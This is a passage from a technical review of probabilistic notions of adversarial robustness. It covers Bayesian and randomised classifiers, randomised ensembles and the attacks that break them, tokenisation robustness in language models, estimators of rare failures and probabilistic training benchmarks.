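| Ordinary training | 1.10% | 8.02% | 4.74% |

Averaging predictions over the posterior gave no meaningful robustness advantage over a single network, and the single network did slightly better on images of digits and clothing. Feng and colleagues also tested smaller radii and found no significant difference.

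A weaker claim is that a Bayesian network's uncertainty identifies adversarial examples, so that they can be rejected. To test this, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and adversarial images and rejected those on which the network was least certain. They averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates from 0% to 99%. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection would score 50%, and a detector that always rejects clean images first would score 12.5%.

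The strongest attack first changes the predicted class and then lowers the uncertainty. Under this attack, dropout and variational inference scored 27% and 20% on digits, much worse than rejecting images at random. Their uncertainty was lower on the attacked images than on the clean ones. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60% on digits, so its uncertainty was still somewhat informative, but its score fell to 41% on clothing.

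Feng and colleagues dispute that the theory explains how real networks behave, but not that it holds in the infinite limit. Their results are consistent with this position because a finite network with an approximate posterior does not meet the theorem's conditions.

The journal version by Bortolussi and colleagues (2025) keeps the claim that Bayesian networks are more robust than ordinary ones, both to gradient attacks and to attacks that do not use gradients. Its introduction and review of earlier work do not mention the re-evaluation by Feng and colleagues. The journal accepted the article in March 2024, so its 2025 publication date is not evidence that it responds to the re-evaluation. The networks' resistance to gradient-free attacks does not establish that they are robust, because a successful PGD attack is enough to disprove robustness.

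## Robustness of classifiers that answer at random

Pinot and colleagues represent a model that answers at random as a probabilistic mapping M. Given an input x, the model draws its label from the distribution M(x). The definitions depend only on these probabilities, whatever the source of the randomness.

### Limiting the change in the distribution

Pinot and colleagues extend prediction-change robustness to such models by comparing distributions instead of labels. They choose a measure d of the distance between two distributions, a tolerance δ and a share γ. The classifier is robust at radius ε if

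P( d(M(x + τ), M(x)) > δ for some τ with ‖τ‖ ≤ ε ) ≤ γ

The probability runs over inputs x from the data. On all but a share γ of inputs, therefore, no allowed perturbation τ moves the output distribution by more than δ. (Their paper writes α for the radius and ε for the tolerance.)

One choice for d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions p and q give to the same set of labels. It equals half the sum of the differences for single labels:

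d_TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_k |p_k − q_k|

If the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" move from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.3. This is also the lowest rate at which answers drawn from the two distributions can disagree, and a two-class program achieves it by using the same random number for both draws. Networks A, B and C in the example are all correct at x*, so M(x*) puts all its probability on "positive". The largest distance from M(x*) within T is 0.2 at ε = 0.4, where an attacker can fool only C, and 0.7 at ε = 0.8.

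The other choice is the Rényi divergence, which compares ratios of probabilities. For an order λ above 1 it is

d_λ(p, q) = 1/(λ − 1) · ln Σ_k q_k (p_k / q_k)^λ

The Rényi divergence approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence as λ falls to 1 and never decreases as λ grows. It also depends on the direction of the change. With λ = 2, the divergence of the new distribution from the old one in the example is 0.69, but swapping the two gives 0.32. If p gives any probability to a label that has zero probability under q, the divergence is infinite, as it is for the three networks at ε = 0.4.

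Pinot and colleagues want both measures because they have different strengths. Total variation suits classification because it is directly about how often labels differ, but it is hard to compute for a noisy network. The Rényi divergence has simple formulas for Gaussian noise and related families, and a small divergence guarantees a small total variation distance. For example, a divergence of 0.1 limits the distance to 0.22.

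For a deterministic classifier, the total variation distance is 0 if the two labels agree and 1 if they differ. So for any δ below 1, the condition at an input x is the deterministic definition with prediction change, and the probability in the formula is the share of inputs that fail it. As with prediction change, a useless model can satisfy the definition. For example, a model that guesses uniformly satisfies it with δ = 0.

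In 2021, Pinot and colleagues dropped γ and required the limit δ to hold for every pair of inputs within distance ε of each other. An earlier section showed that no deterministic classifier with at least two classes can meet such a global requirement when δ is below 1, because its label has to change somewhere. A randomised classifier can meet it if its probabilities change gradually across the border between classes.

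### Why Gaussian noise satisfies the definition

Take any deterministic classifier h, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, and return the label of the noisy image. For perturbations of Euclidean length at most ε, the theorem of Pinot and colleagues guarantees that

d_TV(M(x), M(x + τ)) ≤ 2Φ(ε / 2σ) − 1

d_λ(M(x), M(x + τ)) ≤ λε² / 2σ²

with Φ as in the smoothing formula of the previous section. (The 2021 statement of the theorem prints 2σ in the second denominator, but its proof gives 2σ².)

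The proof of the first bound compares the distributions of the noisy copies of x and of x + τ, which are Gaussians with centres at most ε apart. Their probabilities differ most on the half of the space closer to x. When the centres are ε apart, this half has probability Φ(ε/2σ) under the first Gaussian and 1 − Φ(ε/2σ) under the second, and the difference between these probabilities is the bound.

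The second step shows that h cannot increase the distance. The probability that h returns a label from some set is the probability that the noisy image falls in a certain region, and no region separates the clouds by more than the bound. This is a case of the data processing inequality from information theory. The theorem therefore does not depend on how h works, and it holds for a network of any depth.

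Noise can also enter at a hidden layer. The bound then depends on how far apart the layers before the noise can move two nearby inputs, and the layers after the noise do not affect it.

Randomised smoothing uses the same noise but returns the most frequent label instead of a random one. Pinot and colleagues prove that the most frequent label stays the same if its probability exceeds the runner-up's by at least 2δ. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and σ = 0.25, this gives a radius of 0.26. The smoothing formula gives 0.32 because it uses the two probabilities themselves, not just the difference between them.

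### Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10

A limit on total variation also limits the loss of accuracy. A wrong answer is one particular set of labels, so a perturbation can raise its probability by at most δ. If the global version holds, then

adversarial risk ≤ ordinary risk + δ

Pinot and colleagues take this as evidence that robustness and accuracy need not conflict for randomised classifiers, but they add that a trade-off remains in the choice of σ. In their 2019 experiments, noise of 0.01 left accuracy almost unchanged, but at a Euclidean radius of 0.5 it gives a δ of practically 1, which guarantees nothing. Noise of 0.5 lowers δ to 0.38 and accuracy to 82.4%, so the guaranteed accuracy under attack is about 44%. The 2021 paper reports similar results, with a guaranteed accuracy of 45% at this radius and over 82% accuracy on unaltered images. Its pixel values run from −1 to 1, so a radius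 of 0.5 corresponds to 0.25 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

They also derived a bound from the Rényi divergence and the entropy of the outputs, but it can be very loose. An attack cannot raise the error rate of a model that guesses uniformly among ten classes, yet the bound allows a rise of 90 percentage points.

The 2019 experiments used a large residual network, with noise during both training and prediction. The attacks limited the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ size of the change, and averaged over 80 noise draws at each step:

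| Gaussian noise | Unaltered images | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 3.5% | 3.4% | 38.4% |
| 0.01 | 95.4% | 19.3% | 29.4% | 40.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.4% | 44.8% | 52.3% | 58.7% |

An adversarially trained network kept 45.6% accuracy under the same PGD attack, so the noisy network appeared considerably more robust. But the attack was probably too weak to rank defences, because it left 38.4% accuracy in the first row. The radius was close to the usual 8/255, at which an undefended network should get almost everything wrong. Feng and colleagues, for example, measured 4.7% accuracy for ordinary training. Pinot and colleagues also say that averaging over many more than 80 draws would weaken their results.

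The theorem does not support the 58.7% either, because the ℓ∞ radius of 0.06 on their pixel scale permits changes with a Euclidean length of up to 3.3. At that length, δ is 0.999 even with the higher noise level.

### The largest expected error

Measuring the error itself avoids the need to choose a distance or a tolerance. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues define the adversarial risk of a randomised classifier as

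adversarial risk = E_(x,y) [ max_{x′ in T(x)} P(the answer at x′ is not y) ]

The attacker chooses x′ without seeing the random draw. For a deterministic classifier, the formula becomes the ordinary adversarial risk.

Choosing a classifier at random can lower this worst-case error. Let T contain two inputs, a and b, whose correct label is "positive". Classifier h₁ is wrong only at a, and h₂ is wrong only at b, so each alone has a worst-case error of 1. If the program picks h₁ with probability q and h₂ otherwise, the error is q at a and 1 − q at b. The attacker chooses the input with the larger error. The worst-case error is therefore lowest at q = 1/2, where it is 1/2. With ten classifiers, each wrong at a different input and picked with equal probability, it would be 1/10. If both h₁ and h₂ are wrong at a, the worst-case error is 1 for every q.

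A deterministic rule that answers "positive" whenever at least one of the two classifiers does is even better at this test point, because it is correct at both a and b. However, it makes more mistakes on inputs whose correct label is "negative". Whether randomness helps therefore depends on which deterministic classifiers are used for comparison.

### Competing with the members of the ensemble

The adversarial risk of a random choice is never higher than the average risk of its members, but it can be higher than the risk of the best one. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give the exact condition for beating the best classifier in a given family:

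average matching penny gap > average risk of the members − lowest risk in the family

The gap is the share of classifiers in the family that an attacker can fool separately, minus the largest share that a single perturbation can fool. If the family consists of two classifiers with risks of 0.40 and 0.50, each chosen with probability 1/2, the average gap must exceed 0.05 for the random choice to have a lower risk than the better classifier. If the two have equal risk and no other classifier in the family has a lower one, any positive average gap is enough.

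One of their examples has four data points and uses linear classifiers. The lowest adversarial risk any linear classifier can reach is 1/3, and two classifiers reach it. Choosing between those two by coin toss lowers the risk to 1/4.

Meunier and colleagues treat the general problem as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker's gain is the defender's loss. The defender chooses a distribution over classifiers, and the attacker moves each input within its neighbourhood. In their example from an earlier section, where the inputs at 0 are negative and those at −1 and 1 are positive, choosing between two classifiers by coin toss lowers the risk from 1 to 3/4.

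If the attacker always moves the inputs at 0 to the right, a defender who knows this can switch to the classifier that labels the right side negative, and the risk falls to 1/2. An attacker who moves them left or right at random prevents this, because each classifier then has a risk of 3/4. Neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, so the two strategies form a mixed Nash equilibrium.

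They prove that when both sides may randomise, the lowest risk the defender can guarantee equals the highest risk the attacker can force without seeing the classifier. The proof assumes a bounded, non-negative loss that is upper semicontinuous in the input, meaning it cannot jump up as the input moves away from a point. Under these conditions, strategies arbitrarily close to an equilibrium exist. An exact equilibrium exists if the defender has a best distribution, for example when the family is finite.

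The theorem is a reason to consider random strategies, but it does not show that they are better than deterministic ones. The best random strategy is at least as good as the best single classifier because a random strategy can put all its probability on that classifier. Without an attacker, the lowest risk is the same for both. On CIFAR-10, Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of residual networks against attacks on the whole mixture. Accuracy under attack was just over one percentage point higher than for a single adversarially trained network, and training a mixture of two networks took about four times as long.

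### When a deterministic classifier does as well

In the coin-toss example, a classifier that always answers "negative" has a risk of 1/2, because no attack can change its answer and half of the inputs are negative. This is lower than the random strategy's risk of 3/4. The coin toss looked good only because the family contained just two classifiers.

The two-class theorem of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues guarantees that some deterministic classifier has an adversarial risk no higher than that of the randomised classifier, and a threshold rule produces one. Let p(x) be the probability that the randomised classifier outputs "positive" at x. For each threshold t between 0 and 1, define a deterministic classifier that outputs "positive" exactly when p(x) exceeds t. At least one of these deterministic classifiers meets this bound.

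This follows because the same point is worst for every threshold. If the correct label is "positive", the attacker wants p to be as low as possible, whatever the threshold. The random classifier's adversarial risk is therefore the average risk of the threshold classifiers over all t, so at least one of them has a risk no higher than that average. In the coin-toss example, p is zero between −1/2 and 1/2, and 1/2 outside that interval. Thresholds below 1/2 give a classifier with a risk of 1, and the others always answer "negative", with a risk of 1/2, so the average is 3/4.

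The theorem has three consequences for problems with two classes:

- For every randomised ensemble, a weighted vote of the same members with a suitable threshold does at least as well.
- For every classifier that adds noise to its input, a smoothed classifier does at least as well, provided its threshold may differ from 1/2.
- If the regions that a family's classifiers label "positive" are closed under union and intersection, randomised ensembles from that family never beat its best deterministic classifiers.

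The third holds because the "positive" region of a weighted vote is a union of intersections of its members' regions. Randomness could help in the four-point example because linear classifiers lack the closure property, as two half-planes usually intersect in a wedge.

Despite these results, randomness can still be useful in practice, because a randomised ensemble takes less computation than a vote. For classifiers that add noise to their input, *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general method for removing the randomness while retaining performance, and extends it to the procedures that certify them.

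With three classes, a randomised classifier can have lower adversarial risk than every deterministic one. Suppose there is one input of each class, the inputs lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, and the Euclidean perturbation ball around each has radius 0.55. Any two of the balls overlap, but no point lies in all three. A deterministic classifier can be robust at only one corner, because any two balls share a point that can receive only one label, so its adversarial risk is at least 2/3. A randomised classifier can choose between the two possible labels with equal probability in each overlap, and its worst-case error is then 1/2 at every corner. The threshold argument fails here because one number no longer describes the output distribution. In 2025, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues used graph theory to study problems with more than two classes.

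Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) argue in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that for any deterministic classifier, some randomised classifier performs better, which seems to contradict the two-class theorem. Their proof assumes a different attacker, who uses a deterministic strategy and whose objective includes a term besides the classifier's errors. They also reported 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an adapted PGD attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training.

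### Attacks on the wrong average

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* found that this defence's gain came from a weakness in the attack. The adapted PGD attack follows the gradient of the average loss over the ensemble. When the members are linear, each step is the same as a step against a single auxiliary classifier whose weights are a mixture of the members' weights, and an input that fools this classifier may not fool any of the members.

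Maximising the average loss can miss the worst-case error even when there are only two classifiers. Suppose one of the two is chosen at random, each with probability 1/2. The first answers "positive" if x₁ is above 0, and the second if x₂ is above 0. The true class at (1, 1) is positive, and the attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.2. Lowering x₁ by 1.2 fools the first classifier, so the true worst-case error is 1/2. But the average logistic loss, with x₁ and x₂ as the scores, is highest when both coordinates fall by 0.85. Both scores are then 0.15, so both classifiers are still correct, and even a perfect maximisation of the average loss would give an error of 0.

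The paper proposes an attack called ARC, designed to directly lower the probability of a correct answer. If all members of the ensemble are linear and correct at the original input, ARC always finds a perturbation that fools at least one of them when such a perturbation exists. In tests on CIFAR-10 with five network architectures, ensembles of two networks trained by the 2020 method looked much more robust than a single adversarially trained network under adapted PGD, but were less robust than it under ARC.

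Despite this, Dbouk and Shanbhag continued to work on randomised ensembles, and in 2023 they proposed a new training algorithm, BARRE. They report that it defends several architectures effectively against strong ℓ∞ attacks. Its robustness has still been measured only against particular attacks, and the history of the earlier method shows how much the choice of attack matters.

### Language models

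A language model that samples its answers is also a probabilistic mapping, but it outputs text instead of labels. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the program draws one according to these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token instead, so the output is a fixed function of the prompt and the deterministic definition applies.

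Testing only the greedy answer can miss failures that sampling would reveal. If 1% of sampled answers to a prompt are unacceptable, the greedy answer may still be acceptable, but 100 independent samples will include at least one unacceptable answer with probability 63%.

Total variation is a strict measure for whole texts because small changes accumulate. If a perturbation shifts the distribution of each next token by 0.01, the distributions of 200-token answers can differ by up to 0.87, even if nearly all the answers remain acceptable. It is more practical to define a safe set S of acceptable texts and limit the probability that the answer to the worst prompt in T falls outside S. This is the expected-error definition with "unacceptable" in place of "wrong". If 300 sampled answers to one prompt are all acceptable, the failure rate for that prompt is below 1% with 95% confidence, but this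 guarantee does not extend to the other prompts in T.

*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies neighbourhoods made up of different ways to split the same text into tokens, which images do not have. A tokeniser normally splits a text in one standard way, but the model's vocabulary allows others. For example, "revolution" can be a single token or the sequence "re", "v", "ol", "ution". Since T contains only different splits of the same question, the correct answer cannot change within T, whereas it can within a norm ball.

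A Llama model with about one billion weights, fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions about the letters in words, answered 94% correctly with standard splits. Random splits lowered accuracy by 29.8 percentage points, and a search for the most damaging splits lowered it to 6.1%. Fine-tuning on evenly sampled random splits raised accuracy under the same search to 69.6%, with little or no loss on standard splits. The search examines only neighbouring splits at each step, so the true worst-case accuracy may be lower.

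Random splits reduce accuracy less on other tasks. In tests of a larger Llama model without fine-tuning, they lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 7.4 percentage points on six general question sets. On the letter questions, they lowered it by 13.6 points when the prompt contained ten solved examples with standard splits, and by 5.9 points when the examples had random splits.

In these experiments the model always chose the answer with the highest probability, so it was a fixed function of the split. The randomness came from the training data and the test inputs.

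## Probability over perturbations with a fixed network

The other kind of probabilistic robustness keeps the weights fixed and draws the perturbed input at random. Let V be a probability distribution on the neighbourhood T, such as the uniform distribution on an ℓ∞ ball. A network is then robust at x* with tolerance κ if

P( f^w(x′) is in S ) ≥ 1 − κ, where x′ is a random draw from V.

The tolerance replaces "for all x in T" with "for all but a share κ of the draws". Zhang and Sun require κ < 1/2 because otherwise two classes could each hold the required share of the neighbourhood.

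For example, the two-input classifier with score 2x₁ − x₂ is not deterministically robust at x* = (1, 0.5) with ε = 0.6, because the score is negative in one corner of T. That corner takes up 1/64 of the square, or about 1.6%, so under uniform noise the classifier is robust with κ = 0.05 but not with κ = 0.01.

### What happens at zero tolerance

Setting κ = 0 gives the deterministic definition, except that it allows adversarial examples that occur with probability zero. At ε = 0.5, the two-input classifier fails the deterministic definition only because its score is exactly 0 at the corner (0.5, 1). A uniform draw lands on this corner with probability zero, so the classifier satisfies the probabilistic definition even with κ = 0.

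For a continuous network, the two definitions are equivalent if S includes its own boundary and V gives positive probability to every small region of T. Any adversarial example is then surrounded by a region of other adversarial examples, and a random draw from V lands in that region with positive probability. That probability can still be too small for any test to detect.

### A score with 3,072 weights

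Suppose a linear score has one weight of +1 or −1 for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and the correct class leads by 160ε. An adversary who moves every value by ε in the worst direction lowers the score by 3,072ε, about 19 times the lead. Moving each value by just over 0.052ε in that direction is enough to change the predicted class.

Now let the noise be independent and uniform between −ε and ε for each value. Each change has variance ε²/3, so the total shift has variance 3,072 × ε²/3 = 1,024ε² and a standard deviation of 32ε. The margin is five standard deviations, so by the normal approximation the shift exceeds it about 3 times in 10 million. The classifier is therefore 99.99997% robust to this noise at this input, even though an adversary can change its prediction there.

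The result depends heavily on the noise being independent across values. Suppose all the weights are +1 and the noise, like a change in brightness, shifts every value by the same random amount, again uniform between −ε and ε. The noise on each value has the same distribution as before, but the score now falls by more than the margin 47% of the time.

### Estimating rare failures

Webb and colleagues introduced the measure in 2018 together with a way to estimate very small failure probabilities. Plain sampling would need about 3.5 million draws to find one failure in the example above. Their method, multi-level splitting, approaches the failures in stages:

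1. Draw many perturbations and keep the tenth that lower the margin most.
2. Starting from these, make small random moves that follow the noise distribution but never give back the ground already gained.
3. Keep the worst tenth of the new set, and repeat until the perturbations cause errors.
4. Multiply the shares from all the stages.

Six stages reach a probability of one in a million. In a seventh, about 29% of the draws would cross the border, which gives the 3 in 10 million. A thousand draws per stage are enough for a rough estimate, although each draw may take several runs of the network.

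PROVEN, a method from 2019, calculates a guarantee instead. As Zhao describes it, the method bounds the network between two linear functions and applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that a sum of independent bounded numbers differs from its mean by more than a given amount. For the linear score, this inequality guarantees only that the failure rate is below 1.6%. The Cramér–Chernoff inequality, which two later methods in Zhao's survey use, takes into account more of the noise distribution and can lower the bound to 4 in a million. Both bounds are valid, but they are about 50,000 and 13 times the approximate true rate.

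Zhao's 2025 guide lists 15 papers on such estimators, nearly all about image classification. Two study changes such as rotation instead of pixel noise, and one tests image generators by randomly altering characters in the prompt.

### Branch and bound with probabilities

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) calculates the probability piece by piece, adapting the branch-and-bound method used in deterministic verification. It finds the probability that its linear bounds guarantee a correct or an incorrect output, and after each split it adds up the probabilities of the parts.

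The small network from the section on verification, with score ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), needs only one split. Suppose the noise is uniform with ε = 0.6 and the required probability is 0.9. Without a split, linear bounds show only that the probability of a positive score is between 0.817 and 0.917, so it could be above or below 0.9. After a split on the sign of x₁ − x₂, the score is linear in each part. The part with x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 contributes 0.747 to the probability and the other part contributes 0.170. The total is 0.917, which is above 0.9, so the network passes.

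Wang and Tsiotras tested BaB-prob with Gaussian noise, a required probability of 0.95 and a limit of 120 seconds per case. They compared it with PV, an earlier program that splits the input space instead, and with their own implementation of PROVEN, whose code is not public. The table shows the share of cases each method settled, with BaB-prob using the better of two splitting rules.

| Networks | PROVEN | PV | BaB-prob |
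|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 6 hidden layers of 256 units | 23.3% | 23.3% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers of 32 channels | 3.3% | 0% | 33.3% |
| CIFAR-100, competition benchmark | 49.0% | 7.0% | 57.0% |
| Collision avoidance, 5 inputs | 10.2% | 92.5% | 48.4% |

Splitting the input space works better when there are only a few inputs, but it becomes impractical for images.

Wang and Tsiotras prove that the method always reaches the right answer for ReLU networks if it can calculate the probabilities exactly. In their experiments, they estimated these probabilities by sampling, with confidence above 99.99% in nearly all cases. At a threshold of 0.95, plain sampling gives the same kind of guarantee with very little computation. If a network classifies 180 noisy copies of an image correctly, we can be 99.99% confident that its probability of a correct answer is above 0.95. An analytical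 method is more useful at thresholds such as 0.999999, where plain sampling needs millions of runs.

### Training for most perturbations

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), Robey and colleagues proposed training networks to withstand most perturbations instead of all of them. In support, they showed that for some learning problems, worst-case robustness has a much higher sample complexity (the number of training examples needed to learn a rule that also works on new inputs) than robustness to all but a small fraction of perturbations.

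The reason is easiest to see with a family of classifiers that are correct almost everywhere but have tiny pockets of errors in different places. A classifier whose pockets avoid the neighbourhoods of the training inputs makes no errors there but can still fail near new inputs, and ruling out such classifiers takes many examples. With a tolerance larger than the pockets, every classifier in the family passes, so no examples are needed to rule any out. The argument shows that a saving in examples is possible, but it doesn't establish how large the saving is for real networks.

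Their training method draws several random perturbations per image and minimises the conditional value at risk of the loss, which here is the average loss over the share of draws with the highest losses. Wang, Webb and Rainforth had used a simpler method that adds one random perturbation to each training image.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods with adversarial training on 229 networks and seven data sets. It also includes AT-PR, which searches for the adversarial example at the centre of the largest ball that contains only adversarial examples, and trains on that example. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise columns give the average probability that a correctly classified image is still classified correctly after uniform noise is added.

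| Training | Unaltered images | AutoAttack | Noise up to 0.03 | Noise up to 0.12 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 3 |
| One random perturbation | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 3 |
| Worst share of random perturbations | 89.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 68.3% | 61 |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 160 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 30 |

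Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves robustness to noise "for free", and suggest that separate methods for random perturbations may have limited practical value. But the noise columns exclude images that a network misclassifies without noise, and adversarial training increases the number of such images. Multiplying each noise figure by the accuracy on unaltered images gives the approximate share of all test images that a network classifies correctly both with and without noise. For noise up to 0.03, this share is about 93% with ordinary training and 84% with adversarial training. For noise up to 0.12, it is about 45% and 80%. Adversarial training therefore helps under strong noise, but under weak noise its lower accuracy on unaltered images outweighs the gain in robustness.

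*Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, a preprint from September 2026, proposes another method, which generates training images by gradient steps with added random noise. These steps favour images that are close to the original and have a high loss. The method then weights each image by exp(−β × loss), so that images with an extremely high loss count for less.

The theory behind it rests on a lower bound that the preprint derives with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The bound simplifies to

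P(wrong answer) ≤ (average loss under noise) / (smallest loss of any misclassified input)

With the usual logarithmic loss, the denominator is at least ln 2, or about 0.69, because the softmax value of the correct class is at most 1/2 when an input is misclassified. If the average loss is 0.07, the failure rate is therefore at most about 10%.

On CIFAR-100 with noise of scale 0.2, a wide residual network trained this way kept 67.1% of its correct answers, compared with 59.0% after PGD training and 66.5% for MART, the best of the other methods. MART was less accurate on unaltered images (42.6% against 50.0%). Under a PGD attack, the new method was 17.3% accurate, compared with 24.0% for PGD training.

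The weights can hardly explain the gain. The experiments set β to 0.001, so an image with a loss of 10 receives a weight only 1% smaller than an image with a loss of 0. A difference this small should have almost no effect on training, yet the result was 67.1% with the weights and 64.0% without them. This suggests that much of the three-point gap is variation between training runs. The preprint reports no repeated runs that would show how large this variation is.

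Zhao also co-authored *PRBench*, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* and the work on unknown noise described next, so these studies are not independent confirmation of each other.

### When nobody knows the noise distribution

The brightness example showed that a robustness figure for one kind of noise can be useless for another. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, therefore take the lowest probability over a whole set of distributions on T:

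min over V of P( f^w(x′) is in S ), where x′ is a random draw from V

Strictly, the measure is an infimum, since no single distribution need attain the lowest value. If the set of distributions contains only the uniform one, the result is the ordinary measure. If the set contains every distribution, including those that put all their probability on one point, the result is 0 if T contains an adversarial example and 1 otherwise. This is equivalent to the deterministic definition, with no exception for events of probability zero.

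To estimate the minimum, they train a small network to choose a mixture of Gaussians that causes as many errors as possible. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, correctly classified images stayed correct with these probabilities:

| Perturbation | Share still correct |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.3% |
| Fitted mixture | 76.3% |
| AutoAttack | 0.0% |

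The estimate can only be too high, although they describe it as conservative. Like an attack, the search may miss a more harmful distribution, as their own results show. It lowered the figure to 64.9% when the mixture could depend only on the image's label, but only to 76.3% when the mixture could also depend on the image. The larger family can ignore the image, so it should do at least as well. The 76.3% result therefore doesn't guarantee that robustness stays above that level for unknown noise, even among mixtures of this kind.

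### How uncertain labels limit the tolerant definition

A tolerance also raises the limit that class borders place on robust accuracy. In the earlier example, inputs are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the true class changes at 0.5 and ε is 0.05. An input at distance d from the border has a share (ε − d)/2ε of its neighbours on the other side. It passes if this share is at most κ, so d must be at least ε(1 − 2κ). The best possible accuracy is 90% at κ = 0, 92% at κ = 0.1 and 98% at κ = 0.4.

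Zhang and Sun prove in general that the limit rises with κ. They also show that the best classifier under this definition always gives an input the label it gives to most of the input's neighbourhood. Its predictions therefore cannot switch back and forth over very short distances, and every input that passes with tolerance κ is deterministically robust on some smaller neighbourhood.

In high dimensions, that neighbourhood can be tiny. The linear score with 3,072 weights follows the majority rule because the noise is equally likely to raise or lower it. With κ = 0.1, the required margin is only 1.28 standard deviations, or 41ε, which gives a deterministic radius of 41ε/3,072, about 1.3% of ε. A 10% tolerance therefore allows the higher accuracy but loses almost the entire radius.

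### Is the typical case enough?

Cardelli and colleagues objected in 2019 that safety-critical systems need worst-case guarantees, and that adversarial examples often fill a negligible part of the input space. The linear score supports their objection, because its failures make up 3 ten-millionths of the neighbourhood, but anyone who knows the signs of the weights can find one immediately.

Defenders of the tolerant definition reply that sensor noise is not optimised to hit the worst point. Zhao assigns worst-case robustness to security, where someone chooses the input, and probabilistic robustness to reliability, where engineers already work with acceptable failure rates. Zhang and Sun point out that safety certification in aviation sets failure-rate limits above zero. They also cite accuracy losses of about 5% for training with κ = 0.1, compared with 35% for training aimed at deterministic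 proofs.

The analogy with engineering only works if the tolerance is as strict as an engineering limit. If a camera records 30 images per second, with independent noise in each, a failure rate of 1% means 1,080 errors per hour, while a rate of 3 in 10 million means about one error every 31 hours. Zhang and Sun report that tolerances in the literature range from 1% to 50%.

Whether a probabilistic or a worst-case requirement is appropriate depends on where the perturbations come from. A small κ does not protect against an attacker who can choose the input, but if the perturbations are random and their distribution is known, a worst-case requirement rejects networks that would hardly ever fail. The probabilistic requirement is only as reliable as the assumed distribution. Independent pixel noise is easy to simulate, but fog, blur and changes of light alter many pixels together, and the failure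 rate under them can be orders of magnitude higher.

Randomised smoothing links the two positions, because a classifier that tolerates Gaussian noise with a small κ has a deterministically robust majority vote under that noise. For κ = 0.01 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, the smoothing formula shows that the vote is robust within a Euclidean radius of 0.58.

### Combining both probabilities

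For a Bayesian network, the weights and the perturbation can both be random. One definition covers both:

P_w( P_x′( f^w(x′) is in S ) ≥ 1 − κ )

The inner probability is over perturbations for one network drawn from the posterior, and the outer probability is over those draws. If κ is 0, the definition reduces to P_safe, except that it allows adversarial examples with probability zero. If the posterior contains only one network, it reduces to the tolerant definition for that network.

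At ε = 0.8, none of the networks A, B and C in the three-network example is deterministically robust, so P_safe is 0. Under uniform noise, however, A fails on 7.9% of the neighbourhood, B on 0.2% and C on 34.4%. The combined measure therefore depends on the tolerance:

| Tolerance κ | Networks that pass | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 0.01 | B | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | A, B | 0.8 |
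| 0.35 | A, B, C | 1 |

Averaging over weights and perturbations together gives a probability of 0.89 that a random network classifies a random perturbation correctly. This average does not show that one network in five misclassifies a third of the neighbourhood.

### What "99% robust" can mean

"99% robust" could refer to 99% of perturbations, test images or posterior draws, or to the confidence level of a statistical test. Results for the adversarially trained ResNet-18 in *PRBench* vary widely with the measure used. Under noise of up to 0.03, the images it classifies correctly stay correct with an average probability of 99.6%, and 98.0% of them stay correct with a probability of at least 99%. Including the images it misclassifies without noise lowers the average probability to about 84%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 46.3%.

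A claim of robustness to "99% of perturbations" is hard to interpret without the radius, the noise distribution and the number of samples. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* used 100 noisy copies per image, which is enough for an average over a test set. For a single image, 100 correct answers out of 100 only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3%, which is too weak to support a claim of 99% robustness.
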